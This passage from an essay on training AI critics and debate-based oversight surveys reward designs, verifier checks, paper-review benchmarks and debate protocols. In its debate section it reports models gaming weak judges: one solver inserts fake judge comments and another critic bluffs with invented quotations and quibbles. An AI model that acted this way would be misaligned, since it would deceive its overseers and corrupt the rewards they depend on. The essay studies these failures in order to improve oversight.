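This is hard even with a correct solution to hand. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave critics wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, along with a correct solution to each, and asked them to quote the faulty sentences. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real error in 57 to 67 per cent of the solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model checking its own work, managed about 20 per cent. (GPT-5.2 had also helped decide which errors were real, which probably flatters it.)

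Maniparambil and colleagues also tested whether a model could locate errors without writing anything. The model read the wrong solution with the correct one in view, and its probabilities for each word barely shifted at the errors. The team concludes that locating an error is a search that a model has to carry out by writing. The LMCA judge that answers with a single digit may therefore be a poor substitute for a critic, although nobody has tested it on this task.

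### Five rewards and what they require

A developer can reward a critic in at least five ways, which differ mainly in what the developer has to know.

| The critic earns a reward when | The developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| it marks the flaws that experts marked | where experts see flaws in each text |
| it finds a flaw that someone planted | that the text was good before and that the change made it worse |
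| the author's revision improves on the original | which version is better |
| its verdict matches the known answer | the answer |
| a second model confirms that the alleged flaw exists | how experts rate enough criticisms to train the second model |

Early work used tasks where it was fairly easy to know where the flaws were. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who did not. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then trained critics to find them.

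Expert labels take much longer to produce in harder fields. For one part of their dataset, Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions and evaluate a model's reasoning about it. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the team set those questions aside as unreliable.

### What a false alarm costs

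Suppose a critic reads 100 arguments, of which 20 are flawed. It flags 16 of the flawed arguments and 20 of the 80 sound ones. Its recall, the share of flawed arguments it flags, is 80 per cent, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 44 per cent (16 of 36). An author who revised every flagged argument would change more sound arguments than flawed ones.

If a critic gets one point for every flaw it finds and loses none for false alarms, it can raise its score by flagging anything doubtful. The table compares a critic that does this with four others, first under that reward and then under one that also subtracts a point for each false alarm.

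| Critic | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision | Points for flaws found | Points after subtracting false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 10 | 4 | 71% | 10 | 6 |
| Original | 16 | 20 | 44% | 16 | −4 |
| Eager | 18 | 40 | 31% | 18 | −22 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20 | −60 |

Rewarding a critic for each flaw it finds lowers its precision from 44 per cent towards 20 per cent, which it could reach by flagging arguments without reading them. Subtracting false alarms from the reward gives the cautious critic the highest score of the five. But to count false alarms, a developer must know that the other 80 arguments are good, and showing that a text has no flaws is usually harder than showing that one step is bad.

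Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If half of the 100 arguments were flawed, the original critic would catch 40 and wrongly flag about 12, for a precision of about 76 per cent. A test set with flaws planted in half its arguments can therefore make a critic look much more reliable than it will be in use.

### Rewarding a better revision

Rewarding critiques that help could remove the need to label flaws. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. One model, the actor, answers a problem. The critic, which is the only one trained, judges whether the answer is right and gives feedback, and the actor then revises its answer.

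The team tried three rewards, all based on whether the actor's answers were right:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- 1 if the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes.
- 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

None of these produced a good critic. Under the first two, the critic became too conservative, so the actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers. Under the third, the critic became too aggressive, so the actor corrected more wrong answers but was also more likely to spoil right ones. This isn't surprising, because the critic loses only 0.2 when a right answer is spoiled and gains 1 when a wrong one is corrected.

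The problem is that these rewards don't depend on the critic's verdict. If the critic calls a right answer wrong and the actor sensibly ignores it, the critic still gets the full first reward. Xi and colleagues found that with each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and the revision plays no part. In the second, the critic also has to be useful:

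reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right)

A penalty keeps the critic close to the model that came out of the first stage, so that it doesn't forget how to judge. The results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in per cent, were:

| Critic | MATH: final answers right | MATH: verdicts right | GSM8K: final answers right | GSM8K: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
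| None | 45.7 | n/a | 75.7 | n/a |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| CTRL (rewards the revision only) | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

On two benchmarks outside the training data, Critique-RL beat CTRL by 4.6 points and 0.3 points.

Rewarding the verdict at some point may matter more than the order of the stages. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method scored 48.6 and CTRL scored 46.1. Skipping the first stage gave 47.6, while keeping it but dropping the verdict term and the penalty from the second stage gave 47.3. Each reduced version kept roughly half of the full method's gain over CTRL.

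### Four outcomes of a criticism

A right answer after criticism can mean that the criticism helped or that it did no harm. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, separate these cases by comparing the answers before and after:

| Answer before | Answer after | What the criticism did | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrected it | +1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Corrupted it | −1.0 |
| Right | Right | Left it right | +0.6 |
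| Wrong | Wrong | Left it wrong | −0.1 |

ReCrit trains the model that *receives* the criticism. The model answers a science question, gets a stock comment that is opposing, neutral or supportive, and answers again. The comment contains no information about the answer, so the model has to recheck its own reasoning. Stronger models can fail at this too. On a set of biomedical questions, Qwen3-Max changed 4.7 per cent of its answers from wrong to right after such comments and 7.0 per cent from right to wrong.

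Across benchmarks in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, ReCrit raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.2 to 51.5 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.4 to 55.6 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter one. Part of the gain comes from an extra model that reads the candidate answers and settles on a final one. Without it, the larger model scored 53.0 per cent. The larger model scored only 45.0 per cent when just the final answer was rewarded, so distinguishing the four outcomes helped.

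The small penalty for leaving an answer wrong needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 led to more corrections, but at 0.4 there were fewer corrections and more corruptions.

A developer could use the same weights to train a critic. Suppose an author obeys every alarm, so that each correct alarm repairs an argument and each false one ruins it. The critic that caught 16 flaws and raised 20 false alarms then earns

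16 × 1 − 20 × 1 + 60 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 31.6

A critic that never raises an alarm scores 80 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.1 = 46, more than the original critic. The cautious critic scores 50.6. With these weights, an alarm improves the expected score only if it has at least a 59 per cent chance of being right. If authors check alarms before acting on them, a false alarm only wastes some time, and a developer could reasonably choose weights that lower this threshold.

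### Does the alleged flaw exist?

A critic that reaches the right verdict may still misidentify the step that failed. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to criticise each step of its own mathematics as it worked. The reward for the critiques depended only on whether the last one correctly judged the final answer, so it did not directly check whether the criticisms of earlier steps were true. Over the reinforcement learning, the share of wrong answers that the model recognised rose from 11.4 to 42.6 per cent, but the share of right answers it accepted fell from 98.8 to 89.8 per cent. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong, the model would catch about 2 of them and reject about 1 right answer before this training, and catch about 9 and reject about 8 right answers after it.

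Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered the same gap in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds and gives a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a detail, a verifier that scores it 0.5 gets the full reward even if it lists a correct line of algebra as the problem.

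Their solution is a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and checks whether the alleged problems exist and justify the score. To train it, experts rated the quality of a set of analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward became a product:

reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the analysis

The invented complaint about the algebra now earns 0 if the meta-verifier catches it. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality measure, so part of the increase may only reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

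Some less circular evidence comes from the last two rounds of training, when the team stopped using human labels for new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier checked the alleged flaws, and the proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses. If the meta-verifier confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. Checking an alleged flaw is also easier than finding one, much as checking a citation is easier than judging a whole report.

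The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof therefore gets a reward of 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately, and zero if the model claims it is perfect. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the second check contributed.

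### Finding errors in research papers

Research papers are closer than competition proofs to what a research agent writes, but in May 2025 critics were very bad at finding errors in them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, had a recall of 21.1 per cent and a precision of 6.1 per cent, so about 15 of every 16 errors it reported didn't match a known error.

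Recall has since improved a great deal. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, took the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them, and an agent that divides the paper into sections and checks each one closely found 89.7 per cent. (These figures aren't comparable with o3's, because the errors are a subset and the grading was more lenient about wording.)

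Three other benchmarks use planted errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants them in papers in eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) plants 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) plants 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

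| Benchmark | Best system's recall | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues | 89.7% | No precision figure; 56–65% of surveyed authors called the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 71.6% | In public use, most complaints concerned false positives and minor nitpicks |
| Litvak | 71% | Not measured; the best system made 512 comments on ten papers |
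| Zubeldia and colleagues | 70.6% (astrophysics), 81.1% (machine learning) | For most systems, under 10% of alarms on unaltered papers were clearly false |

The newest models probably do better still, but the false alarms are harder to assess. Jayaram and colleagues explain how a developer can raise recall by accepting lower precision. If a model raises ten issues per run and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a critical error each time, ten runs leave someone with about 100 issues to sift through for a single real error. Their agent has a final step that removes duplicates and searches the web for signs of fabrication.

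The figure of under 10 per cent is encouraging, but it partly reflects how Zubeldia and colleagues count false alarms. They first drop alarms that are open to interpretation, and they don't count an alarm as false if their judges find it ambiguous. Alarms about mathematics were false much more often than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30 per cent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

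Planted errors make precision hard to measure. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that papers also contain real mistakes, and when a critic finds one, an automated scorer will count it as a false alarm. A planted error may also not be an error. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs, does not guarantee that all its model-generated errors are valid.

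Critics also struggle to detect omissions. When Litvak pooled the output of every system, seven of the 100 errors remained undetected, all of them deletions. In one paper, he removed the details of pre-registration (a public plan of the analysis made beforehand) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors picked whichever results looked significant, but no system pointed out this problem. A research agent that leaves out a contrary study creates a similar gap.

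Few of these errors are bad inferences, which matter most here. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers notice bad inferences. They altered papers so that the findings no longer followed from the conclusions, or the conclusions from the results, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. Compared with automatic reviews of the original papers, reviews of the altered ones showed no significant difference in how negative they were, their topics or their scores.

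Critics seem to have improved since. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers, including faulty reasoning. A single prompt found 36.8 per cent of the faulty reasoning, while OpenAIReview, which goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims, found 68.4 per cent. The two studies measure different things, since a review can mention a flaw without becoming harsher overall. But a critic that finds two-thirds of planted bad inferences is useful, provided its other criticisms are worth reading.

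### When experts dispute the inference

These tests mostly exclude flaws that experts dispute. Son and colleagues left out any error that the original authors hadn't acknowledged, because researchers still disagree about the questions many of the papers address. Zubeldia and colleagues left out matters of interpretation.

Experts often disagree even in fields with agreed methods. In another part of FindTheFlaws, two doctors separately reviewed each sentence of model-written arguments about surgical medicine. At least one objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598. Recchia and colleagues label the other 479 ambiguous. One doctor will have missed a problem in some of these, but probably not all.

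Anyone can confirm two flaws in the earlier argument that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy. Accuracy in mathematics held steady rather than improving, and the argument includes no reason why the mathematics result should carry over to philosophy.

Suppose the agent fixes both problems by concluding only that debate training would keep a judge accurate in philosophy, and by adding that critics in philosophy can also expose errors the judge would miss. A critic objects that this won't help the judge when moral intuitions clash. Whether the step is flawed is now a conceptual question, and two philosophers disagree about it. One thinks the objection defeats the inference. The other sees nothing wrong with the step, and replies that many philosophical errors are as plain as the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia.

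Two of the five rewards fail here. One compares the critic's verdict with an answer key, which nobody has. The other rewards the critic when the revision is better than the original, and deciding that again requires a judge trained on expert ratings. A critic could also learn to please such a judge by persuading every author to weaken their conclusion.

Expert labels still work for flaws that experts agree on, including the overclaim about improvement. On the disputed step, a majority vote would mostly teach the critic which school of thought was more common among the labellers. It would be more honest to leave such steps unlabelled or record how the labellers split.

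Planted flaws are more useful than one might expect, because a developer can plant one without answering the larger question. If the developer changes "held steady" to "improved", both philosophers will agree that the argument got worse. But if the rest of the text all counts as sound, the objection about moral intuitions counts as a false alarm, and the critic learns not to raise it. Comparing the altered text with the original, as Dycke and Gurevych do, avoids this problem. The critic could be rewarded for objections that it raises only to the altered version, so an objection that it raises to both would not affect its reward. But the method covers only the flaws that somebody knows how to plant, and those are likely to be cruder than the ones philosophers argue about.

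A second model that checks alleged flaws can also do part of the job. It can confirm that the experiment found no improvement and reject objections to claims the argument never made. But on the clash of intuitions, it would probably reproduce the opinions of whoever rated its training examples. DeepSeek's rule that a proof earns full marks once no confirmed flaw remains would also be hard to apply, because nearly every philosophical argument is open to some reasonable objection.

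The second model could instead have a third verdict, "disputed", for objections on which informed people disagree. The critic would then lose little reward by raising the point about intuitions, and the reader would see it. Each disputed objection would still need to reduce the critic's reward somewhat, or the critic would learn to attach many of them to every argument.

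## Does debate between models reward the better argument?

Debate rewards a critic without anyone having to label flaws. Two models argue, a judge picks the winner, and whatever one model gains the other loses. A critic that raises a bad objection should lose, because its opponent gains by explaining what is wrong with the objection. But the reward goes to whichever model convinces the judge, so its usefulness depends on how often the more convincing model also has the better argument.

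### The game and the case for honesty

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. It has four steps:

1. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
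4. Training makes each debater better at winning.

Once training is over, a developer can skip the debate and use the opening answers.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow these arguments without having known the facts beforehand, and Bob wins unless Alice has a reply.

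The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, opponents will keep exposing a debater's lies, and training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested for each kind of question.

They also explain why a short debate could settle a question that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She has to give separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up and test that one number, and will catch a false total as long as Bob always knows which half is wrong.

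Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this theory, the judge corresponds to a program whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Such a program can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. By judging a debate between perfect players, it could solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes NP and perfect play in board games of limited length.

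The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its answer. The result is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel as they could in a sentence.

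### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguity. But a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater had no practical way to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

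Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows it has prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. If she could reliably tell which, she could factor the number by repeating the process. She can't, so she guesses, and the debate nearly always ends on a range that contains no factors.

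Telling the judge to distrust arguments like this would also count against honest arguments, which can be just as long and complicated. A dishonest critic can say of any of them that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees much the same thing whether the argument is honest or not: a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says there is an error but can't point to it. In the RSA-2048 case, the judge may be able to tell the difference, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find but errors in the proof behind her test are not. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

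They conclude that a debate can show that an argument is sound only if the argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to still hold despite a few. They doubt that many important decisions can be justified this way. An expert may have good grounds for 90 per cent confidence in an answer but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because those grounds include experience and a feel for the subject. In a debate, the expert has to defend a longer argument than the one that convinced them, and may not be able to spot errors in it.

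### Probabilities instead of accusations

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument, so the debate is no longer short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep it short by giving Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and they proceed as follows:

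1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare Bob's first probability with the one that his new probabilities imply, and pay Alice if she called the direction of the error correctly.
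5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of the implied probability.

The payment in each round is, on average,

reward = weight × direction × (implied probability − stated probability)

where the direction is −1 if Alice said "too high", 1 if she said "too low" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim 90 per cent, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 60 per cent. If Alice said "too high", she earns 0.3 times the weight and Bob loses as much. If she said "too low", she pays him. The weights increase from round to round, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late more than recovers her earlier losses.

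Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick the false one and would usually fail. Under the new rules, he can give each subclaim 90 per cent while also stating that one of the ten is false, which gives the original claim a probability of about 0. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's 90 per cent is off by only 0.1. If she does the same thing one level down, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice can't gain much from errors that small.

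But Bob can use the same tactic on a good argument, by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require good arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

The claim that most studies of a drug found that it works might rest on 8 of 12 studies. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 4ε. This argument has ρ = 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, the chance of failure can be as high as 10ε, and ρ = 10.

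The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim she puts forward and that the human verdict in the last round is right. Under all these assumptions, they prove that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed minimum against any Bob, and that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can keep a frequently dishonest Alice below what honesty would earn her. The second guarantee holds even if her argument is unstable, but the protocol then rejects true arguments along with false ones. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it makes the protocol useless for questions that have only unstable arguments.

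The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a procedure that would produce him, but nobody can run the procedure because it requires the true answers. Bob's computations also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. The theorem's original version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the authors later corrected it.

So far, training has not produced a good Bob. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. Training barely changed the smallest prover, and its estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's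 incentives and what training can learn, but they don't consider the theory refuted. I think the size of the models matters more. An experiment can't show whether the rules discourage obfuscation if the players can't break a claim into relevant parts, and this one didn't measure obfuscation.

### Training an author and a critic together

The best evidence that debate can improve training comes from a simpler game, in which Kenton and colleagues let the model writing a solution choose its own answer and measured whether the answers improved. Earlier, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that judges become more accurate when models train to debate. Their debaters instead argued for assigned answers to reading questions, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time.

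One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. As Alice, it solves a competition mathematics problem. As Bob, it reads Alice's solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that solves about two-thirds of the problems itself and stays fixed during training. The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward r is the share of votes for Alice, while Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice gets six votes, the rewards are 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob. Neither the judge nor the opponent sees a player's private reasoning.

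Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes alone, without Bob, and with rewarding her directly for matching the known answer:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two methods, but that gap was only 4.7 points. More importantly, the fall in accuracy mentioned earlier happened without a critic, and Alice's accuracy held up for much longer after the peak when there was one. This matters because a developer can't see the peak when no answers are known, and so can't stop there.

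Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by non-mathematical means, such as inserting comments into her solutions written as if they came from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 per cent of her answers by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Bob took part, Alice didn't make a habit of impersonating them, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

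Some of the stability may reflect slower training, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily, but the evidence for that peak is only four runs with a critic, three without, and one with known answers.

Two other attempts to protect the judge failed. Asking Alice to write her solutions in short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better also sped up the hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness.

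### How critics cheat

Bob's behaviour was less admirable than the results suggest. In most runs, he was instructed to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but conceding reduced his reward, and by the end he rarely conceded. Some of his late critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether "number" meant a real or a complex number. He developed the same habits when he was told from the start to attack every solution.

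The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce this kind of exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players. However, a limit of 150 words may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did take over. That experiment also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the starting model could already solve most of them and the other team limited how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. This is plausible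 but untested. It is also possible that a critic whose reward is 1 − r will learn to bluff whenever bluffing is easier than finding errors, and that the word limit only delays this.

Results with an even weaker judge support the same conclusion. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, accused her of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. Allowing Alice to reply made the judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate, though she also wrote in capitals. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, allowing a reply made no difference.

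It is also unclear how much Bob, the critic, needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed, untrained critic was no better than none, and concluded that Alice and Bob have to learn together. But they also cite a study in which rounds of criticism helped and improving the critic added little. That study simulated training by picking the best of many attempts.

### The verdict was on the answer

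The judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. Suppose she reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and Bob correctly points it out. A judge that follows its instructions should still vote for Alice, and Bob should get nothing for a valid objection. If her reasoning is sound until a slip in the last line makes her answer wrong, she should lose.

This also makes debate harder for the judge. In the game Irving and colleagues had in mind, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge only has to settle that point. Here, a judge who agrees with Bob that a step is invalid still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the whole problem to find out.

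The experiment therefore shows that a critic can help a judge reward correct answers, but not that the reward favours better arguments. Correct answers and good arguments go together fairly well in mathematics, because a bad derivation usually gives a wrong number. In a research report, a careless argument can easily end in a conclusion that happens to be true or that nobody can check.

### When a critic helps a judge

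*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies the judge's performance without training any models. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic states whether it agrees, both argue their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The study compares this with consultancy, in which the strong model argues for its solution without a critic. It scores the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

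| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, so the wording of the instructions matters.

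Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions held in the three pairings that gained. The critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. For example, if the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge works through the program with that input rather than writing only that the critic has raised concerns. In the two pairings without a gain, neither condition held, and the judges did far less checking once a critic had spoken.

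The conditions failed together, so five pairings can't show whether both are necessary. In the paper, the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairings would gain. But a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a mathematics task and ties the gains to whether the judge exceeds a capability threshold.

The gains came mostly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the more useful improvement when the judge's verdict serves as a reward, because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds some reinforcement.

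One independent critique gave the judge nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable, so debate can use much less computation. But these debaters had not trained against each other. A critic that has learned to bluff gives its opponent more to rebut, which may be why the reply did help in the experiment with the weakened judge.

### People changed their minds more usefully than models

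Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with 507 people across five experiments. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, and chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to judge a claim about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of up to 100 words.

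In the basic experiment, where each person judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where one model argued for an assigned answer that was as likely to be false as true, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate therefore improved people's judgments from somewhat below chance to somewhat above it. But they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, so their verdicts would be a poor reward to train on.

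When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Confidence was also informative in individual judges. Across the experiments with debates, judges who were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but would have fewer of them.

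Model judges improved much less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. Most of the proprietary models already had the right answers, so debate had little to correct. To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also told models to hold true or false beliefs. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61, but the others barely changed. I wouldn't read too much into the failures, since a model that sticks to a false belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

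Carro and colleagues also departed from the 2018 game by assigning one debater the false side every time. In that game, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their answers so that nobody would have to lie. Carro and colleagues' experiment is a fair test of whether people can see through a capable liar when someone honest is arguing back, but it can't show whether training would have made the liar stop lying.

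### Persuading and being right

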